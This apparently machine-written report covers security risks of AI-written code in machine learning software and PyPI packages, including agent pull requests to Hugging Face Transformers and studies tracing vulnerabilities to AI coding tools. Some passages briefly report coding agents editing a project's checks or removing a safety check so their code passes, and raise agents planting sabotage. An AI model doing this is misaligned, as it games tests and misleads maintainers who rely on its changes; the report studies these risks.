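# Security risks of AI-written code in machine learning software and open-source packages

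## How code reaches machine learning software

Machine learning software consists of the programs people use to build, run and test AI models. Much of it is open source, so anyone may read the code and propose changes. People wrote nearly all of those changes until a few years ago, but coding agents now write a large share. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. AI-written code is code that an AI model produced, whether or not a person read it before a project accepted it. The PyTorch team, which maintains one of the most widely used programs for training models, reports in its playbook for AI coding (2026) that AI now writes many of the changes the project receives.

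Some of this code will contain mistakes, and some contributors may want to do harm. How far mistakes or malicious code can spread depends on how code gets from a text editor to the computers of people who have never read it, and on who or what checks it along the way.

### From a coding agent's edit to a merged change

Suppose a user reports that a model library gives slightly different answers when it processes several texts together than when it processes them one at a time, and a developer gives the report to a coding agent. Products differ in what happens next, but GitHub, which hosts the code of most projects discussed here, describes a typical arrangement in *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. The agent works in its own temporary computing environment, where it explores the code, makes a plan, edits files on a branch (a parallel version of the project) and runs automated tests. A session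 lasts at most 59 minutes. The agent can then open one pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. The project's maintainers, who have the right to accept changes, can discuss the pull request, merge (accept) it or refuse it.

At this point, the only checks on the code are the tests the agent ran and the developer's own review, if there was one. Copilot users can also set the agent to start automatically, on a schedule or whenever someone reports a problem.

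Pull requests from AI coding agents are now routine. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, all of which had received at least one from an agent. They traced 9,428 of the pull requests, about 4%, to five coding agents, and maintainers had merged 7,293 of those. The true share was probably higher even when the data ended in November 2025, because the count relied on traces such as branch names and signature lines, which developers can easily leave out.

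Once the pull request is open, the project's servers run automated checks on it. Hugging Face's *Pull request checks* describes the checks for Transformers, a large model library that the company maintains. Some check the code's layout, imports, and data types, and whether copied blocks of code still match their originals. Others are tests that run a piece of the library and compare the result with the expected one. Running every test for every change would take too long, so a program works out which parts of the library depend on the edited files and runs only the tests for those parts. Tests that download real models or need heavy computation run only when a maintainer starts them during review.

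Tests catch only the problems someone thought to check for. In the example, the checks will expose a bad repair if one of them compares the answers for grouped and single texts. Otherwise, the bad repair may well pass. If the agent wrote both the repair and the new test, the same misunderstanding may affect both.

A person then reviews the change. The PyTorch playbook requires a human to read every line of AI-written code bound for the main repository. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* makes the person who submits a change responsible for reviewing every line and asks them to disclose any use of AI. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so someone else must review it.

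It is harder to establish how much of the code people read in practice. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5.5% of merged pull requests showed no visible interaction. However, that study had first narrowed its sample from 11,048 pull requests to the 9,799 that humans had reviewed, so the two figures describe different populations. A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

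The rules for merging code vary by project. At PyTorch, a contributor needs approval from the maintainers of every module the change touches and then asks a bot to merge it, according to a contributor's guide from the Linux Foundation. Maintainers earn their position through earlier work. To become a maintainer of the part of PyTorch that builds and tests the software, a person needs at least six accepted changes, including one in the last six months, and no objection from the current maintainers (PyTorch, 2026). The decision to merge therefore depends on trust in a person's record as well as on the code.

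### Source code and the released package

Most users will not install the merged change directly from the project's source code. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes how it reaches them. A build tool first turns the source code into one or more package files. A source distribution contains the code and may need a further build step on the user's machine. A wheel contains only the files the user needs, ready to unpack. If the project has compiled parts, the wheel includes machine code that a person cannot easily read. The maintainers then upload the package files to a package registry, a public store from which developers install software. Python's is the Python Package Index (PyPI).

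The source code that reviewers read is separate from the released package that users run. The two should match, but these basic steps do not guarantee it, and anyone with upload rights can publish a file whose contents no reviewer has seen. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Vet a Python Package Before Installing It* reports that malicious versions of the AI packages LiteLLM and Lightning appeared on PyPI before any matching source release appeared on GitHub.

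Large projects test merged code for a period before releasing it. PyTorch creates a separate branch for each new version, builds release candidates (trial versions) from it, and releases the final candidate as the stable version. In their instructions for updating PyTorch, the developers of vLLM, a PyTorch-based program for running models, recommend testing against these candidates. Such testing is useful, but it mainly checks whether the software still works. Smaller projects may release code within minutes of merging it.

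The registry checks who is uploading each file. Traditionally, the sender presents a token, a long-lived password for programs, and anyone who steals it can also publish. A newer method, which PyPI calls trusted publishing, uses short-lived credentials that identify the build service and repository the upload comes from. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 20% of the year's file uploads used trusted publishing and 17% included an attestation, a signed record of where the package came from. None of these methods show whether the code is sound.

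PyPI mainly checks the form of uploaded files. The checks that PyPI (2026) describes reject files that depart from the packaging standards or have a version number longer than 128 characters. PyPI also flags new projects whose names appear to imitate existing ones. No person reads the code before it goes public. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the number of new projects at 700 to 800 a day, which would make such a review difficult. The search for malicious code happens mostly after publication. Outside researchers scan packages, users send in reports, and administrators quarantine or remove packages they confirm to be malicious. In 2025 PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day.

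Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). An attacker with a stolen token can therefore no longer add a poisoned file to an old version that people have long relied on.

The last step is installation. A user types a command, and an installer such as pip fetches the package, its dependencies (the other packages it needs to run), and their dependencies in turn. If the user keeps a lock file, which lists exact versions with a checksum for each, the installer takes only those files. Without one, it may fetch new code every time. PyPI estimated from download figures that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. These users receive a new release within hours, with no further decision by anyone, whether it contains the repair from the example or harmful code.

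### The layers of machine learning software

The machine that receives the code usually runs several kinds of program that build on one another. PyTorch, a training framework, supplies the basic operations for computing a model's output and adjusting its weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training. Transformers, a model library, is built on PyTorch. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers*, the library defines each model once, in PyTorch, and training tools and inference engines build on that definition instead of using their own. vLLM, an inference server, loads a trained model and answers requests. Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), runs tests on a model and computes its scores. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, records the settings and results of each run so that researchers can compare them later.

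A fault in a lower layer can affect the layers above it. According to the instructions for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a user who wants to test a model on a local machine must also install PyTorch and Transformers. If the repair in the example left Transformers giving slightly wrong answers, an Inspect score could change even though Inspect's own code had not.

Faults here also matter because these programs have access to API keys and model weights. The same instructions tell users to place an API key, which gives access to a paid AI service, in the machine's environment, where other programs running in that session can usually read it. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026), a talk from the foundation that runs PyPI, described credentials as prime targets for attackers. According to PyPI's report, keys taken from one developer's machine may let the thief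 publish under that developer's name and so reach more machines. An inference server has the model's complete weights in memory, and for a company that keeps its weights private, they may be its most valuable asset. The security guide for vLLM therefore tells operators to block every incoming connection except the one on which the server takes requests.

Evaluation scores are a less obvious asset. The UK AI Security Institute uses the program Inspect for many of its evaluations of the most advanced models, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Developers deciding whether to release a model, or officials judging whether it is dangerous, see the scores such a program produces but rarely the program itself. An error in the scoring code can make a model look safer or more capable than it is, without causing a crash or any other sign of trouble.

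### Three risks, and the problem of intent

Public discussion often runs together three different things that can go wrong on this path.

The most common problem with AI-written code is an unintentional flaw. People introduce such flaws too, and agents do not clearly introduce more of them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people, and found that those from agents were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. The study counted bugs in general, not security flaws specifically. However, agents increase the amount of code to review. The PyTorch team says it is limited by human review now that code is easy to produce, and a reviewer with forty changes waiting may miss a flaw they would notice when rested.

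An outsider can also exploit the way packages are chosen, published or installed, without having to get anything past a reviewer. The attacker might register a name that users will confuse with another, or steal the token a maintainer uses to publish. The project's source code may stay clean throughout, so better code review would do little to help the victims.

Deliberate sabotage is a change that a contributor, human or AI, makes to harm the software or its users. In 2024, a person who had become a maintainer of xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems rely on, planted a backdoor in it that allowed hidden access. An AI agent with permission to edit code or publish packages has some of the same opportunities. The categories can overlap, since an agent that publishes a malicious package commits sabotage by a route that outsiders also use.

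A defence against one of these may be useless against another, so they should be kept distinct. SLSA, a framework of security standards for the software supply chain, makes a related distinction in *Supply chain threats*. Source integrity means that the source code represents the producer's intent and went through the expected process, while build integrity means that the package comes from the correct, unmodified source. A package can have perfect build integrity and still contain a saboteur's change that reviewers merged. Version 1.0 of SLSA did not cover threats to the source, which, according to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, include an authorised person making an unauthorised change.

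The word "intent" makes that definition hard to apply. Suppose that the agent's repair also removes a check on which files the library may load. The agent may have removed the check as the quickest way to make a failing test pass, or somebody may have wanted it gone. The code change and the resulting security hole are the same in both cases. GitGuardian, a security company, cites the "hypocrite commits", in which researchers deliberately tried to introduce vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, as an example of how hard it can be to tell good faith from bad in a large project. An earlier SLSA text describes an organisation's intent as difficult to define and uses approval by two authorised people as a substitute. This makes it harder for one person to act alone, but both reviewers may still miss the same problem.

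Any evidence of intent is usually found outside the code, in the agent's instructions, its session log, and the contributor's messages and other work. This evidence does not always survive. Copilot's cloud agent leaves commits and logs that others can inspect, but GitHub warns that decisions made with an assistant on a developer's own machine are lost unless somebody commits them. When an agent writes the code, the person who opened the pull request may not know what is in it.

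Some code is clearly malicious, such as a routine in a model library that collects passwords and sends them to an unknown server. But reviewers cannot tell from the code alone whether the account's owner wrote it, someone used the owner's stolen token, or an AI agent produced it, and if so, on whose instructions.

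## Agent-written contributions to Hugging Face Transformers

Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, is the best-documented case of coding agents contributing to machine learning software. In March 2026, one of its maintainers posted a screenshot of the incoming pull requests in the company's chat and wrote, "I think we need to do something drastic." More pull requests were arriving each day than the team could review, and most came from coding agents. The company then studied the agents' pull requests and published the results in *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026).

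### What the agents sent

The study covers 772 pull requests from June 2025 to April 2026, which a language model sorted by purpose. Of these, 326 (42%) proposed features, such as support for a new model, and 299 (39%) proposed bug fixes. Another 97 (13%) changed documentation, mostly by translating it. The remaining 50 were chores, including changes to the project's automated checks.

The number of agent-written pull requests rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. The share that changed documentation fell from 24% to 5%, while the share that added features grew from 31% to 43%. Pull requests that changed something other than documentation therefore rose from about 33 a month to about 159. This increase matters more for security than the total does, because documentation errors such as bad translations rarely create vulnerabilities.

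Many of the agent-written contributions duplicated one another. One issue (an entry in the project's public list of problems and tasks) asked for the same mechanical change to many model files. Thirty-nine people sent nearly identical pull requests, each for a different file. A maintainer reviewing them individually would have repeated the same work 39 times, though one combined pull request could have replaced them all. Hugging Face also reports that when someone describes a visible bug, ten or twenty attempts to fix it often appear within hours.

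Hugging Face does not explain how it decided that an agent had written a pull request, or how often it got this wrong. Agent-written code is hard to identify. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. Searching only for the account name of one agent, Claude Code, found 3.3% of the commits (saved changes) they could attribute to it when they also searched for its signature in commit messages. A count based on visible traces can therefore miss most of an agent's work. It can also rise because more people leave the traces in place.

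The language model sorted the pull requests by title and description, without judging the code. A pull request described as a bug fix counts as a defect fix even if the bug never existed. The percentages therefore show what kinds of work contributors said they were doing. The study does not report how many of the 772 changes were correct, were merged by the maintainers, or had security flaws.

In an independent study, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026. Transformers had 454 of these, more than any other project. Those 454 came from 298 authors, and the maintainers merged none of them. Across all the projects, the monthly number rose from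 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May.

These labels record the maintainers' opinions, and a maintainer may mistake a beginner's clumsy work for an agent's. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any pull requests labelled this way, and projects that close unwanted work without labelling it are not counted. Transformers may rank first partly because its maintainers label consistently. The 454 pull requests also cover a different period from Hugging Face's 772, so dividing one number by the other would not give a rejection rate.

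### How volume becomes a security problem

More than a hundred issues and pull requests on Transformers are active each day. A single maintainer can usually sort through them while the rest of the team works on longer projects. If this took a full eight-hour day, each item would get less than five minutes. According to Hugging Face, the teams doing this work are as small as ever.

When reviewers receive more changes but have no more time to review them, they must spend less time on each change, let the queue grow, or reject some changes unread. Hurried reviewers miss more flaws, a longer queue delays fixes for real vulnerabilities, and rejecting changes unread may discard such a fix.

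This would be true even if agents wrote code as safely as people do, and in some settings they seem to. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents with human contributors and finds that, in popular projects, the agents' pull requests were no more likely to contain "security smells", patterns that often point to a weakness. But if one in fifty agent-written pull requests contained a security flaw, Transformers would have received about one flawed change a month in the summer of 2025 and more than three in April 2026, at the rates Hugging Face reports, with the same people checking for flaws.

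Some indirect evidence suggests that agents' changes get less attention. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues of closed pull requests from agents and from people in the same projects. People intervened in a smaller share of the agents' pull requests. The typical pull request from either group had no comments on specific lines of code. The comparison doesn't show that rising volume caused the difference, since agents may also receive simpler tasks.

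Automated reviewers do not necessarily reduce maintainers' workload. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and went through about 14% more comments on each one, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

The large number of agent-written pull requests also makes a hostile contributor harder to notice. Maintainers might once have been suspicious of a new account with no history in the project that offered a plausible repair its owner could not explain, but many well-meaning students now fit that description. Among the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, maintainers said they suspected malicious code in three, including one in Transformers that involved suspicious dependencies. The suspicion may have been mistaken, and three is a small number, but maintainers gave no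 reason for flagging 439 others, all but 100 of which were in Transformers or Click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs. Raskin and colleagues think fatigue is a likely explanation, although the maintainers may have chosen not to argue. Either way, the public record does not show whether reviewers looked for anything worse than poor quality.

Another flagged pull request to Transformers edited the project's automated workflow. Raskin and colleagues treat it as a possible case of an agent that its user did not fully control. Agents sometimes change a project's checks to make their code pass, though a saboteur might make the same edit.

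Hugging Face says most people who submit agent-written contributions are not adversarial. It describes many of them as computer science students or junior developers who believe they are helping but don't know enough to tell whether their agent's output is correct. The company says blocking them outright might put them off open source altogether.

Hugging Face also argues that bad repairs can point to real bugs. The defect fixes cluster in a few areas, such as loading models and converting text into tokens, the numbered pieces that a model processes. If 28 pull requests report problems with that conversion, the code probably needs attention, even if none of the repairs is right. The company therefore suggests treating such contributions as "token donations", because the sender has paid for an AI model to search the code and the maintainers can use what it found without accepting the repair.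 It has built programs that group duplicates so that a maintainer can look at one combined change. It also merged hundreds of the agents' changes into a separate copy of the library, and the scores on a few small benchmarks stayed the same.

The argument about contributors' motives rests on Hugging Face's experience, since the study did not measure them. It is probably right about most contributors, which means that grouping duplicates and teaching beginners could remove much of the load. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because one hostile contributor among several hundred honest ones is enough. If twenty agents run on the same model, they may also all make the same mistake, and grouping their work will carry that mistake into the combined change. Hugging Face accepts that someone still has to review what its tools produce. It found that running an AI quality filter over every incoming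 pull request used up its subscriptions within hours.

### How the contribution rules tightened

Hugging Face has tried to guide agents throughout the study period. In June 2025, it added a file of instructions for agents to the repository, and one of the notes on that change reads "repeatedly underlining 'WRITE LESS, ROBOT'" (Hugging Face, 2025). When the volume of contributions grew, the company considered blocking people based on the age of their account or their record of accepted work, but it worried that this would shut out newcomers and relied mainly on written rules. It made those rules stricter in mid-2026, between versions 5.10 and 5.14 of the library.

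| | Version 5.10 | Version 5.14 |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the project | Asked not to submit pull requests written purely by an agent; may use agents for drafting and diagnosis | Asked not to use agents to create issues or pull requests |
| Pull requests that maintainers will probably close without review | Those that appear fully agent-written | Those that appear agent-written |
| Agents acting on their own | Asked not to open issues or pull requests | Same |
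| "Theoretical bugs" that rarely cause problems in practice | No rule | Generally not worth fixing, unless an attacker could exploit them |

In both versions, Hugging Face tells contributors that anyone who just runs an agent and submits the result is "merely a middleman between the reviewers and the agent", because the reviewers could have run the agent themselves. It asks contributors to do what agents tend to do badly, such as reproducing the reported problem, finding the change that introduced it, and checking whether other models in the library have the same fault. Agents often trust a user's mistaken diagnosis and then try to fix something that wasn't broken.

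The exception for exploitable bugs is new in 5.14. A flaw that users never run into by accident may still be useful to an attacker, and agents that search through code are well placed to find such flaws. However, the exception fits poorly with the rule on closing pull requests, because a maintainer who closes an agent-written change without reading it will not learn that it fixed a vulnerability.

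The newer rules are also unclear for beginners. In the opening notice, Hugging Face asks first-time contributors not to use agents, but in a later section it still welcomes AI-assisted contributions that a person has checked and disclosed. The later section is presumably meant for people who have contributed before, but a newcomer who reads only that section would not know this.

The rules depend on honesty, but contributors often don't disclose that they used AI. Only about 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined disclosed it at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Since version 5.14, first-time contributors have had a further reason not to disclose using an agent, because their work may be closed if they do. A saboteur would have even less reason to admit it. Raskin and colleagues found that a bot now supports the rules by flagging pull requests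 to Transformers based on the sender's profile, including how new the account is.

Established contributors face fewer restrictions, and they use agents too. In its description of *mlinter*, a tool that checks the library's model files, Hugging Face writes that much of the work of adding and adapting models in Transformers now involves a coding agent. The agents' code looks right and runs, but it misses unwritten conventions, which the tool checks for automatically. The pull requests that maintainers reject as slop are therefore only the visible part of agents' work on the library. The rest comes from people the maintainers know, who can get changes accepted more easily. A policy that favours people with a record also offers little protection against someone who patiently builds one, as the xz attacker did.

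Other projects have gone further. The drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue automatically close every pull request from outside, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. Their maintainers still welcome bug reports and discussion but have their own agents write the code. Vercel, a web hosting company, kept pull requests open on its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, and set up a team of agents to work through a backlog of almost 800. Vercel says that four weeks later, these agents were writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged.

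Refusing outside code removes one way for a hostile stranger to attack a project. It also gives more of the work to agents that the maintainers trust, so a fault or an attack that affects those agents could do more damage. Projects also lose their usual way of finding new maintainers. Fred Schott, who created Flue, sees this as a risk and asks what happens to such a project when its few maintainers go on holiday.

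### AI-written code elsewhere

Transformers differs from other projects mainly in how much its maintainers have published. PyTorch has said that AI writes many of its pull requests, but its statement gives no percentage. Maintainers of vLLM, the inference server, have also flagged pull requests as slop, according to Raskin and colleagues. Some had no evidence of testing, and one changed code that the project was already phasing out. In another case, the maintainers banned the author.

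The AI companies report much higher shares for their own code. In June 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). By November, a Europa Press headline put the share at 90% (*Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). The newer figure comes from Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public, which it later amended. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese summary of the amended filing, puts the share at over 90% of code contributions in September. It adds that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as the average for 2024. No engineer can read 45 times as much code, so people must be reading a much smaller share of it closely or checking it in other ways.

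Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that this figure covers only Google's new code and that the share across the industry remains unmeasured. According to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido* (2026), by October Pichai no longer considered the percentage a useful measure, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

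Public repositories show lower but rapidly growing shares. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that, across a million repositories the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical, the share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Khosravani and Mockus counted commits in projects where they had found at least one by an agent. The agents' share of commits in those projects grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

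The newest figures, from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), run to 1 December. In a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests, 17.8% carried an agent's mark. For October, the share across 32 programming languages was 30.1%. The samples cover different sets of projects, so the difference does not mean that agent use fell in November. Of the agent work that Amplifying sorted by field, 36% went into AI and machine learning projects, far more than into any other field. Amplifying gives no separate figure for evaluation software.

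Estimates of agent use are higher when measured by project than by change, because a single trace is enough to count a project. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects showed signs of coding agents by February 2026. A follow-up on newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), describes agents as already ubiquitous in its sample.

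All of these public figures are probably too low, partly because some ways of merging a pull request erase the agent's signature from the project's history. Which agents appear also depends on whether a survey counts pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their data with a separate collection of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in that collection but only 843 commits in their data, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. A survey of pull requests alone, like Hugging Face's, would miss most projects where developers use Claude Code.

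Whether anyone else looked at the code matters at least as much for security. Amplifying examined 268 agent-written pull requests that projects merged between late July and late August 2026, excluding personal projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The rate varied widely between products. Most pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent had a human reviewer, while most from Codex and Devin did not.

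## Security flaws traced to AI-written code

Vulnerabilities that AI coding tools have introduced into released software are hard to count, because a published vulnerability rarely comes with a record of who or what wrote the faulty lines. In May 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, a US university, began tracing such vulnerabilities case by case. They publish the results in Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI model, often without reading the code.

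### How the radar traces a flaw

The Vibe Security Radar works backwards from the repair. Suppose a program lets outsiders read files they should not see, and its maintainers fix this and publish a warning. The tracing then has five steps:

1. The radar collects the warning, called a security advisory, from public databases. Most advisories have a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.
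2. It looks in the advisory for a link to the commit that fixed the flaw. If there is no link, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.
3. A language model reads the fix to identify the type of flaw and the files that matter. The radar then runs "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from.
4. It checks those earlier commits for signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line that names the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. It ignores bots that only do routine maintenance.
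5. A language model examines each signed commit and judges whether it really introduced the vulnerability. The radar drops the case if no signed commit did.

According to Starlog's *Vibe Security Radar*, which describes the radar's code, the program tries to recover the original commits from GitHub when merging a pull request has erased a signature. Starlog also reports that a language model screens cases first and is right about 80% of the time when it flags one, and that an AI agent then investigates the project's history in more depth.

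Git blame is probably the weakest part of the method. It shows who last changed a line, but that person may only have tidied it. If the flaw is a missing check, there is no faulty line to look up. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes such automatic tracing as unreliable and adds that AI agents reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

A signature also proves only that a tool helped produce the commit, so a person may have written the faulty line. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which searches for similar traces in security fixes, therefore calls its cases "candidate AI-associated" without claiming that a machine wrote the code.

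### What the count includes and misses

The lab found 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. About 18 more from 2025 brought the total to 74 by 20 March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* classifies 14 of the 74 as critical and 25 as high risk. They include flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine or get past a login. The latest count on the lab's site is 78, with data to 24 March.

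The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that Claude Code's signature was on 27 of the 35 cases from March, with four for GitHub Copilot, two for Devin, and one each for Aether and Cursor. For the whole period, Intelligibberish's *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes* attributes 49 of the 74 cases to Claude Code and 15 to Copilot. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while the suggestions Copilot makes as a developer types leave no trace. Because of this difference and because Claude Code is very widely used, the counts cannot show which tool writes safer code.

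The March figure of 35 is a small share of all published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, revised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs a few months into the year. That averages about 5,500 a month, of which 35 is 0.6%. The lab's March count stopped on the 20th, so the share for those days was closer to 1%. Both percentages are rough because some of the lab's cases have no CVE number and the actual total for March may have differed from the average.

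Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-introduced vulnerabilities is five to ten times what the radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 by March. This would raise the March share to between 3% and 10%. His main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories. Its developers rely heavily on AI but have removed most of the signatures, so the lab can confirm only about 20 cases. The estimate is plausible, but it depends on how typical OpenClaw is, because the radar would miss much less in a project that keeps its signatures.

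The radar also cannot trace most advisories, because only 24% of the 46,831 it had scanned by 24 March, or about 11,200, had a fix to work back from. Vulnerabilities often go unnoticed for years, so many of those published in early 2026 must be in code older than the agents. The low share is therefore not evidence that AI writes safer code than people do. Zhao told The Register that it reflects "detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality".

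The rise from 6 cases to 35 in two months is also hard to interpret. Khosravani and Mockus found that the agents' share of commits in projects that used them roughly quadrupled between December and March, so the number of flaws would have grown even if the code had stayed equally safe. People were also reporting more vulnerabilities of every kind. Private reports to GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 later in the year, according to *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a newsletter from the security company Pixee.

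A few projects can dominate such a small sample. The 20 or so OpenClaw cases made up more than a quarter of the 74, and OpenClaw accounts for five of the ten most recent cases on the lab's site. In one of those five, the program checked a sender's display name, which the sender can change, against a list of approved senders. Another of the ten is in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. None of the ten is in a library for training or evaluating AI models, so they offer little direct evidence about the software most relevant to this report.

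### What controlled tests find

Researchers have also given AI models programming tasks and checked the code for flaws, which avoids the problem of missing signatures. They found flaws far more often than one might expect from the radar's figures.

The Register describes an early test of AI-written code, which researchers at Georgetown University published in 2024. *Broken by Default* (2026) applies formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to check a program, to code from newer models. Veracode and DryRun Security have also run tests, but both companies sell tools for finding security flaws and so have an interest in high numbers. Constantin (2026) reports on Veracode's test in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, and Help Net Security covers DryRun Security's in *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*.

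| Test | AI models | Task | What counted as a flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | Five, including GPT-4 | Short pieces of code | A bug flagged by a program that checks code mathematically | About 48% of the pieces had a flaw |
| *Broken by Default* | Seven, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 500 prompts per model | A vulnerability in the code | 55.8% of the outputs had a flaw |
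| Veracode (vendor) | More than 100 | Coding tasks with no instructions about security | A weakness on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of risks to web applications | About 44% of the tasks produced a flaw |
| DryRun Security (vendor) | Claude Code, Codex and Gemini | Two applications, built through 30 pull requests | An issue that DryRun's AI code reviewer found | 26 of the 30 pull requests had a flaw |

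Test designers choose tasks in which a security mistake is easy to make, and most everyday changes to a library are not like that, so these percentages do not describe AI-written code in general. The rate also varies greatly with the type of task. In *Broken by Default*, it was 87% for tasks involving integer arithmetic and 67% for those involving memory allocation. Python largely handles both for the programmer, so these results matter more for the compiled parts of a library such as PyTorch than for its Python code.

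DryRun's test is closer to ordinary work because the agents built whole applications step by step. However, its headline total of 143 issues is misleading, because the final scans of the six finished versions found 53 in total. The larger number must include issues that the agents later fixed or that DryRun counted in more than one scan. Some of the 53 may not be the agents' work, because the first scan of one application found nine issues before the agents added any features.

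Every version included code to limit how many requests a user can make, but no agent connected it to the application. In the game, all three agents checked users' identities on ordinary web requests but not on a second type of connection. Anyone reading the file that contains the check would think the application was protected. Scanners that search for known bad patterns tend to miss this kind of flaw because every line that is present looks correct.

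Zhao argues that AI models repeat the same mistakes, so one flaw may exist in thousands of projects. DryRun found ten types of flaw that recurred across agents and tasks, which supports the first part of this argument. The repetition also helps defenders, because they know what to look for.

Studies of real code find flaws less often when they count individual files than when they count whole applications. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public repositories whose authors credited an AI tool. A scan found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, and the rate was highest for Python, the main language of machine learning. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed applications it examined. These results are compatible because an application has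 many files, and a flaw in any of them makes the whole application count as vulnerable.

### Whether people write safer code

These figures don't include a rate for people doing the same work, so they don't show that AI models write less secure code than people. In a fair comparison, developers of similar skill would do the same tasks, some with AI and some without. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually have no matching human code, and that repository studies don't compare an AI model's code with a person's code for the same function.

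In a 2022 experiment, Perry and colleagues compared participants who had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model with participants who did not. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. The study's abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*.

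This is good evidence about the assistants of 2022. Since then, OpenAI has replaced that model many times, and agents now run and test their own code. The finding about overconfidence may hold up better today, because it concerns people. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites later work by Ji and colleagues in which developers trusted AI output too much, skipped careful review and rated it more secure than human code.

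*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a more recent comparison, also favours human-written code. It found that AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-severity vulnerabilities. It compares finished code and does not measure what happens when a developer and an agent work together and someone reviews the result.

The choice of tasks can affect how agents compare with human developers, as it does in another benchmark, SusVibes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes the benchmark, in which agents add features to real projects. A human developer originally built each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed, so an agent that made half of them insecure would still have done better than the original developers. But the benchmark leaves out features that people built securely the first time, so it can't show whether agents or people write safer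 code overall.

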